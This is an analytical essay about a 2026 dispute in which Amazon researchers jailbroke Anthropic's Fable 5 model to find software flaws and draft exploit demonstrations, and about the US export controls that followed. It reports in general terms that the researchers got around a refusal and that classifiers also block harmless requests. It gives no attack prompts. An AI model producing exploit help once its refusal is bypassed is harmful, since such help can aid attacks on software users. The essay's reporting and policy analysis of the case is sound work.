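Anthropic disputed the importance of this from the start. In its statement of 12 June, it described the flaws as few, minor and previously known, and said other public models could find them without any jailbreak. It then spent two weeks checking, and by the end of June had found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could also write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller and cheaper model than Fable 5.

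Anthropic also has an explanation of why the safeguards failed. It uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless requests that its cautious classifiers block. In its view, the Amazon researchers got only requests of this kind past the safeguards, and these are the requests for which a failure matters least.

Anthropic had an interest in protecting its product and its flotation, so its own assessment needs some outside support. Most of this comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws and sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive. Anthropic gave her the Amazon report privately and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her, according to an excerpt that Willison reposted.

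Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had used open-source programs with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Turning the model's answers into working scripts took several manual steps. In her view, Fable 5 had done what defenders need a model to do every day, and Anthropic could not remove that ability without making the model worse at defence. She denied that the researchers had bypassed the safeguards.

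That last claim goes too far. Fable 5 had refused a more direct request for the same kind of help, so the researchers did get around a refusal. Moussouris herself told the Washington Examiner that they were "trying to bypass the Fable guardrails" to make the underlying Mythos model look for flaws (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*). She was more accurate about the drawbacks of a fix, since Anthropic's new classifier blocks more harmless requests.

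Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, reached a similar view of the danger. He told The Wall Street Journal that the Amazon report showed Fable 5 finding bugs in at least four programs, which he considered "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information", GeekWire reported. It is not clear how much of the report he had seen, and Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read it.

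### The experts' open letter

Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, organised an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. It had just over 40 signatures on Sunday 14 June and nearly 150 two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories included the chief executive of the security company Sophos and a security researcher at Nvidia. They argued that the restrictions had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", and that several other models could do what Amazon had got Fable 5 to do.

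Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the Amazon report. They were judging descriptions of the finding and drawing on what they knew about other models. Their 150 signatures are good evidence that security teams consider this kind of help normal and useful, but little evidence about what Amazon found.

Stamos knew more than most of them because he had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he said the worry was Fable 5's ability to write a "proof of concept", a demonstration that a flaw can be exploited. This can serve as a blueprint for an attack, but it also helps defenders understand what to repair. He said only the Mythos models could turn one into a complete automated attack. He added that nobody could give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and tell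 it to find every security bug, and that Amazon did not claim otherwise.

Stamos's account is a point in Amazon's favour. If he is right, the researchers did not exaggerate the result, and the alarm started somewhere between their report and the White House.

The letter criticises the government's decision, and its signatories do not appear to have accused Jassy of anything. Defense One (2026) reports that they asked for rules made in consultation with industry and academics, and for enforcement that gives a company "appropriate time" to fix a problem. Their main technical argument supports Jassy a little. If many models can find and exploit flaws, it was unfair to restrict only Anthropic's, but reasonable to worry about frontier models in general, as Jassy reportedly told Bessent he did.

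### What the comparison with other models leaves open

The critics' comparison has a weakness, because a task that Haiku 4.5 can complete is too easy to show how much more Fable 5 could do. The jailbreak is a reason to worry about Fable 5's safeguards even if the output was harmless. The important question is whether the same jailbreak would have worked on a harder problem that only a Mythos-class model can solve.

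Mowshowitz considers this argument and accepts it for many other cases. He rejects it here because he thinks Fable 5 behaved as its developer intended, so no safeguard failed. He suggests settling the matter with a test on real software that has an unrepaired flaw Mythos could exploit and weaker models could not. People who do not know where the flaw is would try to exploit it, some using Fable 5 with the jailbreak and others using Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. If the first group did no better, the jailbreak would add nothing. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but its published evidence compares models on the flaws in Amazon's report.

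Anthropic defended itself partly by pointing out that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. A commenter on *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, a LessWrong forum post, questioned whether only universal jailbreaks matter. The commenter also objected that no outside body had tested all of Anthropic's protections together and certified them as good enough, so the public had to take the company's word for it.

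### The government's own tests

A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests, rather than relying only on Amazon, once it became clear that the issue needed attention. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency found Anthropic's first changes insufficient. Both agencies employ specialists and had more access to the models than most outside critics, so their opinion deserves weight.

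But the government has not published its results, and the blog post *Amazon Told the White House to Kill Anthropic Fable Model* on flyingpenguin complains that officials have declined to describe their "proof". Its author is a friend of Moussouris, but the complaint is fair. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Once and Future Fable 2*, doubted that weekend that experts at either agency had influenced the decision, because the news reports mentioned only senior White House officials. The later Axios account shows that the experts were involved in judging the repair, but not that they recommended the shutdown.

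Anthropic, by contrast, says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Its account and the official's can both be true. A safeguard may stop nearly every attack and still fail against one known technique, and a first attempt to block that technique may not work well enough. In that case, the agencies would have wanted a better fix without necessarily believing that the jailbreak had made Fable 5 dangerous.

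According to the published accounts, the government ran these tests after Amazon's warning, so Jassy did not know the results when he spoke to Bessent. Alarming results could support his judgement in hindsight, but they would not be evidence of what he believed on 11 June.

### Why a weak finding does not prove a bad motive

On balance the finding looks minor, although nobody has ruled out that the same jailbreak could have reached something worse. This doesn't show that Jassy acted in bad faith, because that depends on what he believed when he raised the concern.

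Jassy is not a security researcher, and he presumably relied on what his staff told him. They could not consult an agreed scale either. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry had no common way of describing how severe a jailbreak is, and that governments had no standard for when to act. The scale it proposed afterwards scores a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
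- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could discover it

Amazon's finding would score low on the scale's first criterion if Anthropic's comparison is right. It might score high on the last, because by all accounts the method was simple. Two people applying the scale in good faith in June could therefore have disagreed about whether to tell the government.

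The two possible mistakes also had different consequences. Jassy might expect to waste some officials' time if he reported a trivial jailbreak, but he might share responsibility for a serious attack if he kept quiet about a dangerous one. An honest person weighing these consequences would sometimes report a finding that he thought was probably harmless. The comparison changes if Jassy expected the report to cause a shutdown, but we can't tell from the weakness of the finding whether he did.

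According to Luta Security, the researchers gave the same tasks to Mythos and to Opus. This is awkward for Amazon, because the researchers may have had evidence that Fable 5 was not doing anything special. If they told Jassy this and he did not tell Bessent, he misled Bessent, at least by omission. If they did not tell Jassy, or if he mentioned it and Bessent missed the point, the failure was in communication.

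Mowshowitz thinks it was mostly the latter. He compares the conversation to a game of telephone between two people without technical training. He still holds Amazon partly responsible, because he believes its researchers knew the result was harmless and should have explained this properly, but he presumes they alarmed the government by accident. No published account describes what Jassy's staff told him, which would be better evidence of his motive than any further test of Fable 5.

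### How researchers usually report a flaw

Security researchers who report a flaw to a product's maker customarily wait for a fix before publishing the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University allows 45. If the maker does not respond, or if the flaw affects many companies, researchers go to an organisation that coordinates such cases, in the United States often the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

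Herrera and Nolan reported that Amazon told Anthropic promptly, and if so, Amazon followed the first part of the custom. But Kahn had written three days earlier that it was unclear when the two companies were first in contact. Mowshowitz quotes a claim from a person familiar with the matter that Jassy tried to phone Amodei before calling Bessent, and went to the government because Amodei did not pick up. Mowshowitz finds that reason hard to believe, and suggests that Jassy may have been trying to warn Amodei about what he was going to do. A missed call would be a poor reason to go to a cabinet secretary, since Amazon dealt with Anthropic every day and could have reached somebody else there. But if Jassy did try to call, he was probably not trying to surprise Anthropic.

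Amazon departed much further from the custom on timing, because Anthropic had at most two days to respond before the call. But the usual periods of 45 or 90 days are a poor guide here. A software maker has to get a repair onto millions of computers it doesn't control, while Anthropic runs its own classifiers and can replace them for everyone at once. Those periods also limit when a researcher may publish a flaw, and Jassy did not publish one.

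Anthropic can reply that a private report to the government can still do harm. A coordinating agency helps a company repair its product, but the officials who heard from Amazon could take the product off the market, and did so a day later. That makes the short notice more serious than it would have been in a confidential report to CISA.

Nobody had yet agreed how to apply the custom to AI models. On 13 May, members of Congress told Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, that existing processes could not handle the number of flaws AI systems were finding. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Latta (2026), asked him to develop a plan with industry. It concerned flaws that AI finds in other software and did not settle how to handle jailbreaks. Axios expected the clearinghouse in the executive order to sort reports of jailbreaks too, but the government was still setting it up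 in mid-June. On 17 July, five weeks after Jassy needed somewhere to report his finding, Moussouris wrote about the clearinghouse's launch.

### Why Jassy went to the Treasury

The Treasury is a strange place to report a jailbreak because it does not test AI models. CAISI had been testing Anthropic's models before release, and the National Security Agency employs some of the government's best hackers. Staff at either could have read the Amazon report and asked how Fable 5 compared with older models. Bessent was much less able to judge whether the finding was important. Anyone who suspects Jassy of wanting trouble for Anthropic could argue that he chose a very powerful official with little technical knowledge.

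But Bessent had led the administration's response to Mythos for months. Axios reports that he raised the alarm about it early, worked with Susie Wiles to restore contact between Anthropic and the administration, and helped finish the June executive order. Besides the clearinghouse, that order put the Treasury in charge of a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, alongside the departments of War and Homeland Security, according to DLA Piper's *“Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security” Executive Order* (2026). CISA was the more obvious choice, but Axios says the administration had sidelined it.

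Jassy may not have chosen the route himself. Fortune reports that White House officials encouraged him to speak to Bessent, and it would have been odd to refuse and go to a testing laboratory instead. The Next Web reports that he also took the findings to Lutnick and Cairncross. If so, he did reach the official responsible for cybersecurity policy, Cairncross, but he also pressed the matter harder than a single call made at the White House's suggestion would imply. The main accounts of Jassy's own conversations do not mention Lutnick or Cairncross.

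Bessent's role explains why he was told about the jailbreak, but not why Amazon's chief executive was the one who told him. Amy Herzog, the security chief of AWS, could have briefed the government's specialists and answered their questions. A call from Jassy was bound to sound more urgent than a technical briefing, and it was less likely to cover the limits of what his researchers had found.

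## Whether Jassy expected a shutdown

Gizmodo asked in its headline why Jassy would "try to kneecap" Anthropic, and Axios raised the question of why Amazon would "strike such a disruptive blow" against a company it had invested in. Both phrases treat the shutdown as the purpose of the call. But a person can report a danger without wanting or expecting the response that follows. If Jassy did not expect a shutdown, he did not knowingly put billions of dollars at risk, and the call is much less puzzling.

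Some of the harshest commentary criticized how officials responded to Jassy's warning and did not address why he gave it. The journalist Ashlee Vance, for example, accused the government of pettiness. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who briefly served in the administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular" or extreme hawkishness about national security, Nolan reported.

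### What the government was already considering

The government had quarrelled with Anthropic over foreign access to Mythos before Amazon found the jailbreak. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise, Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that would receive the model through Project Glasswing. The administration approved the list, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* (Kim, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not at first identify them, and that the administration considered export controls at the time.

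One of the additions was a telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. WIRED identified it as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that the White House ordered Anthropic to revoke the company's access days before the directive. Anthropic complied right away, according to The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*. SK Telecom denied any connection with China. Its parent group does a lot of business there and held a stake in a state-owned Chinese carrier until 2009, which is weak grounds for suspicion in 2026. Officials may have been just as angry that they learned about the 50 organisations so late.

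The White House told Axios that it had threatened Anthropic with export controls during this quarrel, but a source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off the telecoms firm without any such threat.

The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* concludes that the order was "already locked and loaded" and that Amazon's finding was the last straw. It also points out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post, whose sources were anonymous. This account suits Amazon because Jassy's call matters less if the government was already ready to act. But Axios reported the earlier threat from its own sources, and WIRED identified the telecoms company. Only the claim about the National Security Agency seems to depend on the Post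 alone.

The terms of the directive also suggest that officials had more than the jailbreak in mind. Amazon's researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, yet the directive also covered Mythos 5, which the Glasswing partners were using with its cybersecurity safeguards already lifted. It also singled out foreigners, although an American criminal could use a jailbreak just as well. A dispute over who had access to Mythos abroad would explain both terms better than a flaw in Fable 5 would. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official gave another reason that Friday, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. That reason would have equally justified stopping the release on 9 June.

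Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that the order was partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Fortune reported that the group used the jailbreak Amazon found, but Albergotti's article mentions only access to the model, so his source may have meant SK Telecom. Anthropic says the White House never raised this suspicion, so if it did influence the decision, the company had no chance to answer it.

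All this makes the call a smaller cause of the shutdown, but without it the order probably would not have come when it did. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the release of Fable 5 and that the government had not objected. Anthropic says it had explicit approval. So the officials who wanted controls had not got them by 9 June. They got them three days later, and the most obvious change in between was Amazon's finding, together with the calls from other companies. The White House then checked that finding with the National Security Agency, which had reportedly wanted controls already.

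Without Jassy's call, the government might have imposed the same order later for another reason. He may not have known how close the government was to acting. The press does not appear to have reported the telecoms dispute until after the shutdown, and nothing published shows Jassy had heard about it. Amazon could have learned of it as a Glasswing partner, but that is speculation.

### The competing accounts of 12 June

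David Sacks says that Anthropic brought the order on itself. According to Tom's Hardware, he said the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and acted "reluctantly" after Amodei declined. An unnamed official likewise told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding had led to the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Other unnamed officials told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of requests, and that Bessent told Amodei directly that he was making a bad decision.

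A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's initial position was "no, we're not going to do anything". The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to act.

Accounts also differ on how much time Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to pull the model. An Anthropic source described a call at 1 p.m. that gave the company 90 minutes. Both could be true if the administration did not make clear that morning what would happen if Anthropic kept the model online.

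The dispute over whether Anthropic refused may be partly about what counts as a refusal. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor and that other models could produce the same results. Officials who wanted immediate action could have taken that as a refusal, while Anthropic thought it was still discussing what to do.

The government also offered less of a choice than Sacks implies. Anthropic needed more than two weeks to produce a fix that satisfied the government, so an order to fix or withdraw the models within 90 minutes was in practice an order to withdraw them. Herrera and Nolan add that, according to press accounts, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no current AI model can meet that standard.

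Still, Anthropic could have taken Fable 5 offline voluntarily while it argued its case. A pause might not have satisfied officials who already wanted controls before the release, but it would have removed their most urgent argument.

If the officials are right, the shutdown depended on a decision Amodei made after Jassy's call. Jassy could reasonably have expected Anthropic, which had long warned about the dangers of AI, to cooperate as soon as the government asked. If Anthropic is right, it had almost no chance to prevent the order, and Jassy could have foreseen the shutdown just by knowing how ready the government was to act. The officials' account is therefore more favorable to Jassy, though it makes Anthropic look worse. Even on that account, he would have had to expect some harm to Anthropic, since a voluntary pause would also have taken its newest product off the market.

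### What Jassy could have foreseen

The United States had never used export controls to stop a commercial AI model that the public was already using. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that Trump had delayed an executive order creating a voluntary reporting system for advanced AI because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. The slimmed-down order he signed on 2 June explicitly barred mandatory licensing. Anyone following these decisions would have had good reason to think that the administration did not want to decide which models companies could sell. The administration imposed a licence requirement on two models ten days after Trump signed the order.

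Anthropic also seemed to be getting on better with the government. It had been working with officials on a controlled rollout of Mythos before the wider release, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Jassy took his concern to Bessent, who had helped restore contact between Anthropic and the White House. If Jassy had wanted the harshest response, he might have done better to approach somebody at the Pentagon, which was fighting Anthropic in court.

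Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the cloud storage company Box, doubted that Amazon expected the shutdown. He was judging from outside Amazon, but an executive would not normally expect a security finding in a new model to lead to a ban. People find jailbreaks in AI models all the time, and developers usually respond by adjusting the safeguards.

Herrera and Nolan, however, consider it "almost certain" that Jassy knew about the tension between Anthropic and the administration. He very likely did, since Amazon is a Pentagon contractor and the ban on using Claude in Pentagon work applied to it too.

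That dispute also weakens the argument that Jassy could not have foreseen an unprecedented order. The "supply chain risk" label was unprecedented too, so he knew that officials were willing to take unusual measures against Anthropic. He may have had a further hint on the day itself. If Fortune's account is right, White House officials responded to his remark by encouraging him to take the matter straight to a cabinet secretary, so he knew they were taking it seriously by the time he spoke to Bessent.

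However, Jassy could have known that officials disliked Anthropic without expecting them to shut down its models within a day. He could have expected an angry phone call, a demand for a better classifier or a delayed government contract. Herrera and Nolan themselves write that it is unclear whether he expected export controls.

Jassy's call is easier to explain if he thought it was unlikely to hurt Anthropic. If he saw only a 1% chance of a 10% fall in Anthropic's value, the expected cost to Amazon was about $190 million. Amazon's relationship with the federal government could easily be worth that much, and so could avoiding blame for a cyberattack.

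### Intending, foreseeing, risking and misjudging

Saying that Jassy "knew what he was doing" could mean several things. The Model Penal Code, a template for many American states' criminal laws, distinguishes between acting with purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Nobody has suggested that the call was a crime, but similar distinctions help separate the possible meanings.

Jassy intended the shutdown if he wanted it, for its own sake or as a means to something else. He foresaw it if he was practically certain it would follow but did not want it. A dentist, for example, foresees that an injection will hurt but would be pleased if it didn't. Jassy ran a known risk if he thought a shutdown was a real possibility and called anyway. He misjudged the situation if he never considered a shutdown or thought it much less likely than he should have.

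| State of mind | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Intending a shutdown | Jassy asked officials for one, or objected when they proposed a milder remedy |
| Foreseeing it | Amazon prepared to lose Fable 5, perhaps by moving AWS customers to another model before the order |
| Running a known risk | An adviser warned Jassy that officials might overreact, or he discussed the possibility with them |
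| Misjudging it | Messages within Amazon showed surprise, or Jassy tried to get the order softened on the Friday |

The public has almost no evidence of whether Jassy expected a shutdown. The best evidence would be a record of the conversation with Bessent, which neither the government nor Amazon has published.

The evidence that Jassy intended a shutdown is weak. No published account reports that he asked for one, and expressing concern about every laboratory's models, as he reportedly did, would have been an odd way to get one company banned. AWS's later help with Fable 5's safeguards is also modest evidence that he didn't intend it.

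There is also no sign that Amazon prepared to lose the model. AWS lost Fable 5 in the same shutdown, and nobody has reported that it warned customers. But the order came a day after the call, so Amazon would have had little time to prepare even if Jassy had been sure of the outcome. Warning customers would also have revealed his conversation with the government.

It is harder to tell whether Jassy knowingly risked a shutdown or misjudged the risk. He knew about the political tension, which suggests that he should have seen some risk, but that doesn't show he thought about it during a conversation that may have begun on another subject. Executives sometimes mention a problem because it is on their mind and consider the consequences only later.

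Knowingly taking a risk would not necessarily have been wrong. Under the Model Penal Code, taking a risk is reckless only if the risk is both substantial and unjustifiable. If Jassy believed that Fable 5 could help criminals attack banks or hospitals, he could have justified a fairly high risk of an excessive government response. Even a small risk to Anthropic's business would have been hard to justify if he thought the jailbreak was trivial.

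### The call as a blunder

Mowshowitz remarked that Jeff Bezos, who founded Amazon and ran it until Jassy succeeded him in 2021, would never have done it. The remark implies that the call was bad judgment by a less shrewd executive, which fits Mowshowitz's view that Amazon alarmed the government by accident. An accident would also explain why the commercial motives seem so inadequate, because if Jassy didn't expect the damage, he didn't need to expect a gain that outweighed it.

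The comparison with Bezos can't be tested, since he never had to make this decision. It also seems more persuasive than it should because everyone discussing the call now knows that the government shut down the models, and outcomes usually look more predictable after they happen. If the same call had led to a quiet request for a better classifier, hardly anyone would have heard of it.

The call was a blunder only if Jassy could have known better on 11 June. He could have left the matter to his security staff or given Anthropic more time. Failing that, he could have told Bessent plainly that Amazon was not recommending a ban and that its researchers had found only a limited problem. No published account mentions him saying this, but the accounts are too brief to rule it out. If he left it out with a government that had already punished Anthropic once, he was careless, even if nobody could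 have predicted the exact form of the order.

Jassy may also have felt some ill will toward Anthropic without expecting a shutdown. He might have wanted officials to embarrass the company a little, or to make it delay and repair its new model, without imagining that they would force the model offline for nearly three weeks. Gizmodo's "warning shot" explanation would then no longer face the objection that a shutdown put too much of Amazon's money at risk. But the scale of the shutdown would also not be evidence of how much Jassy resented Anthropic.
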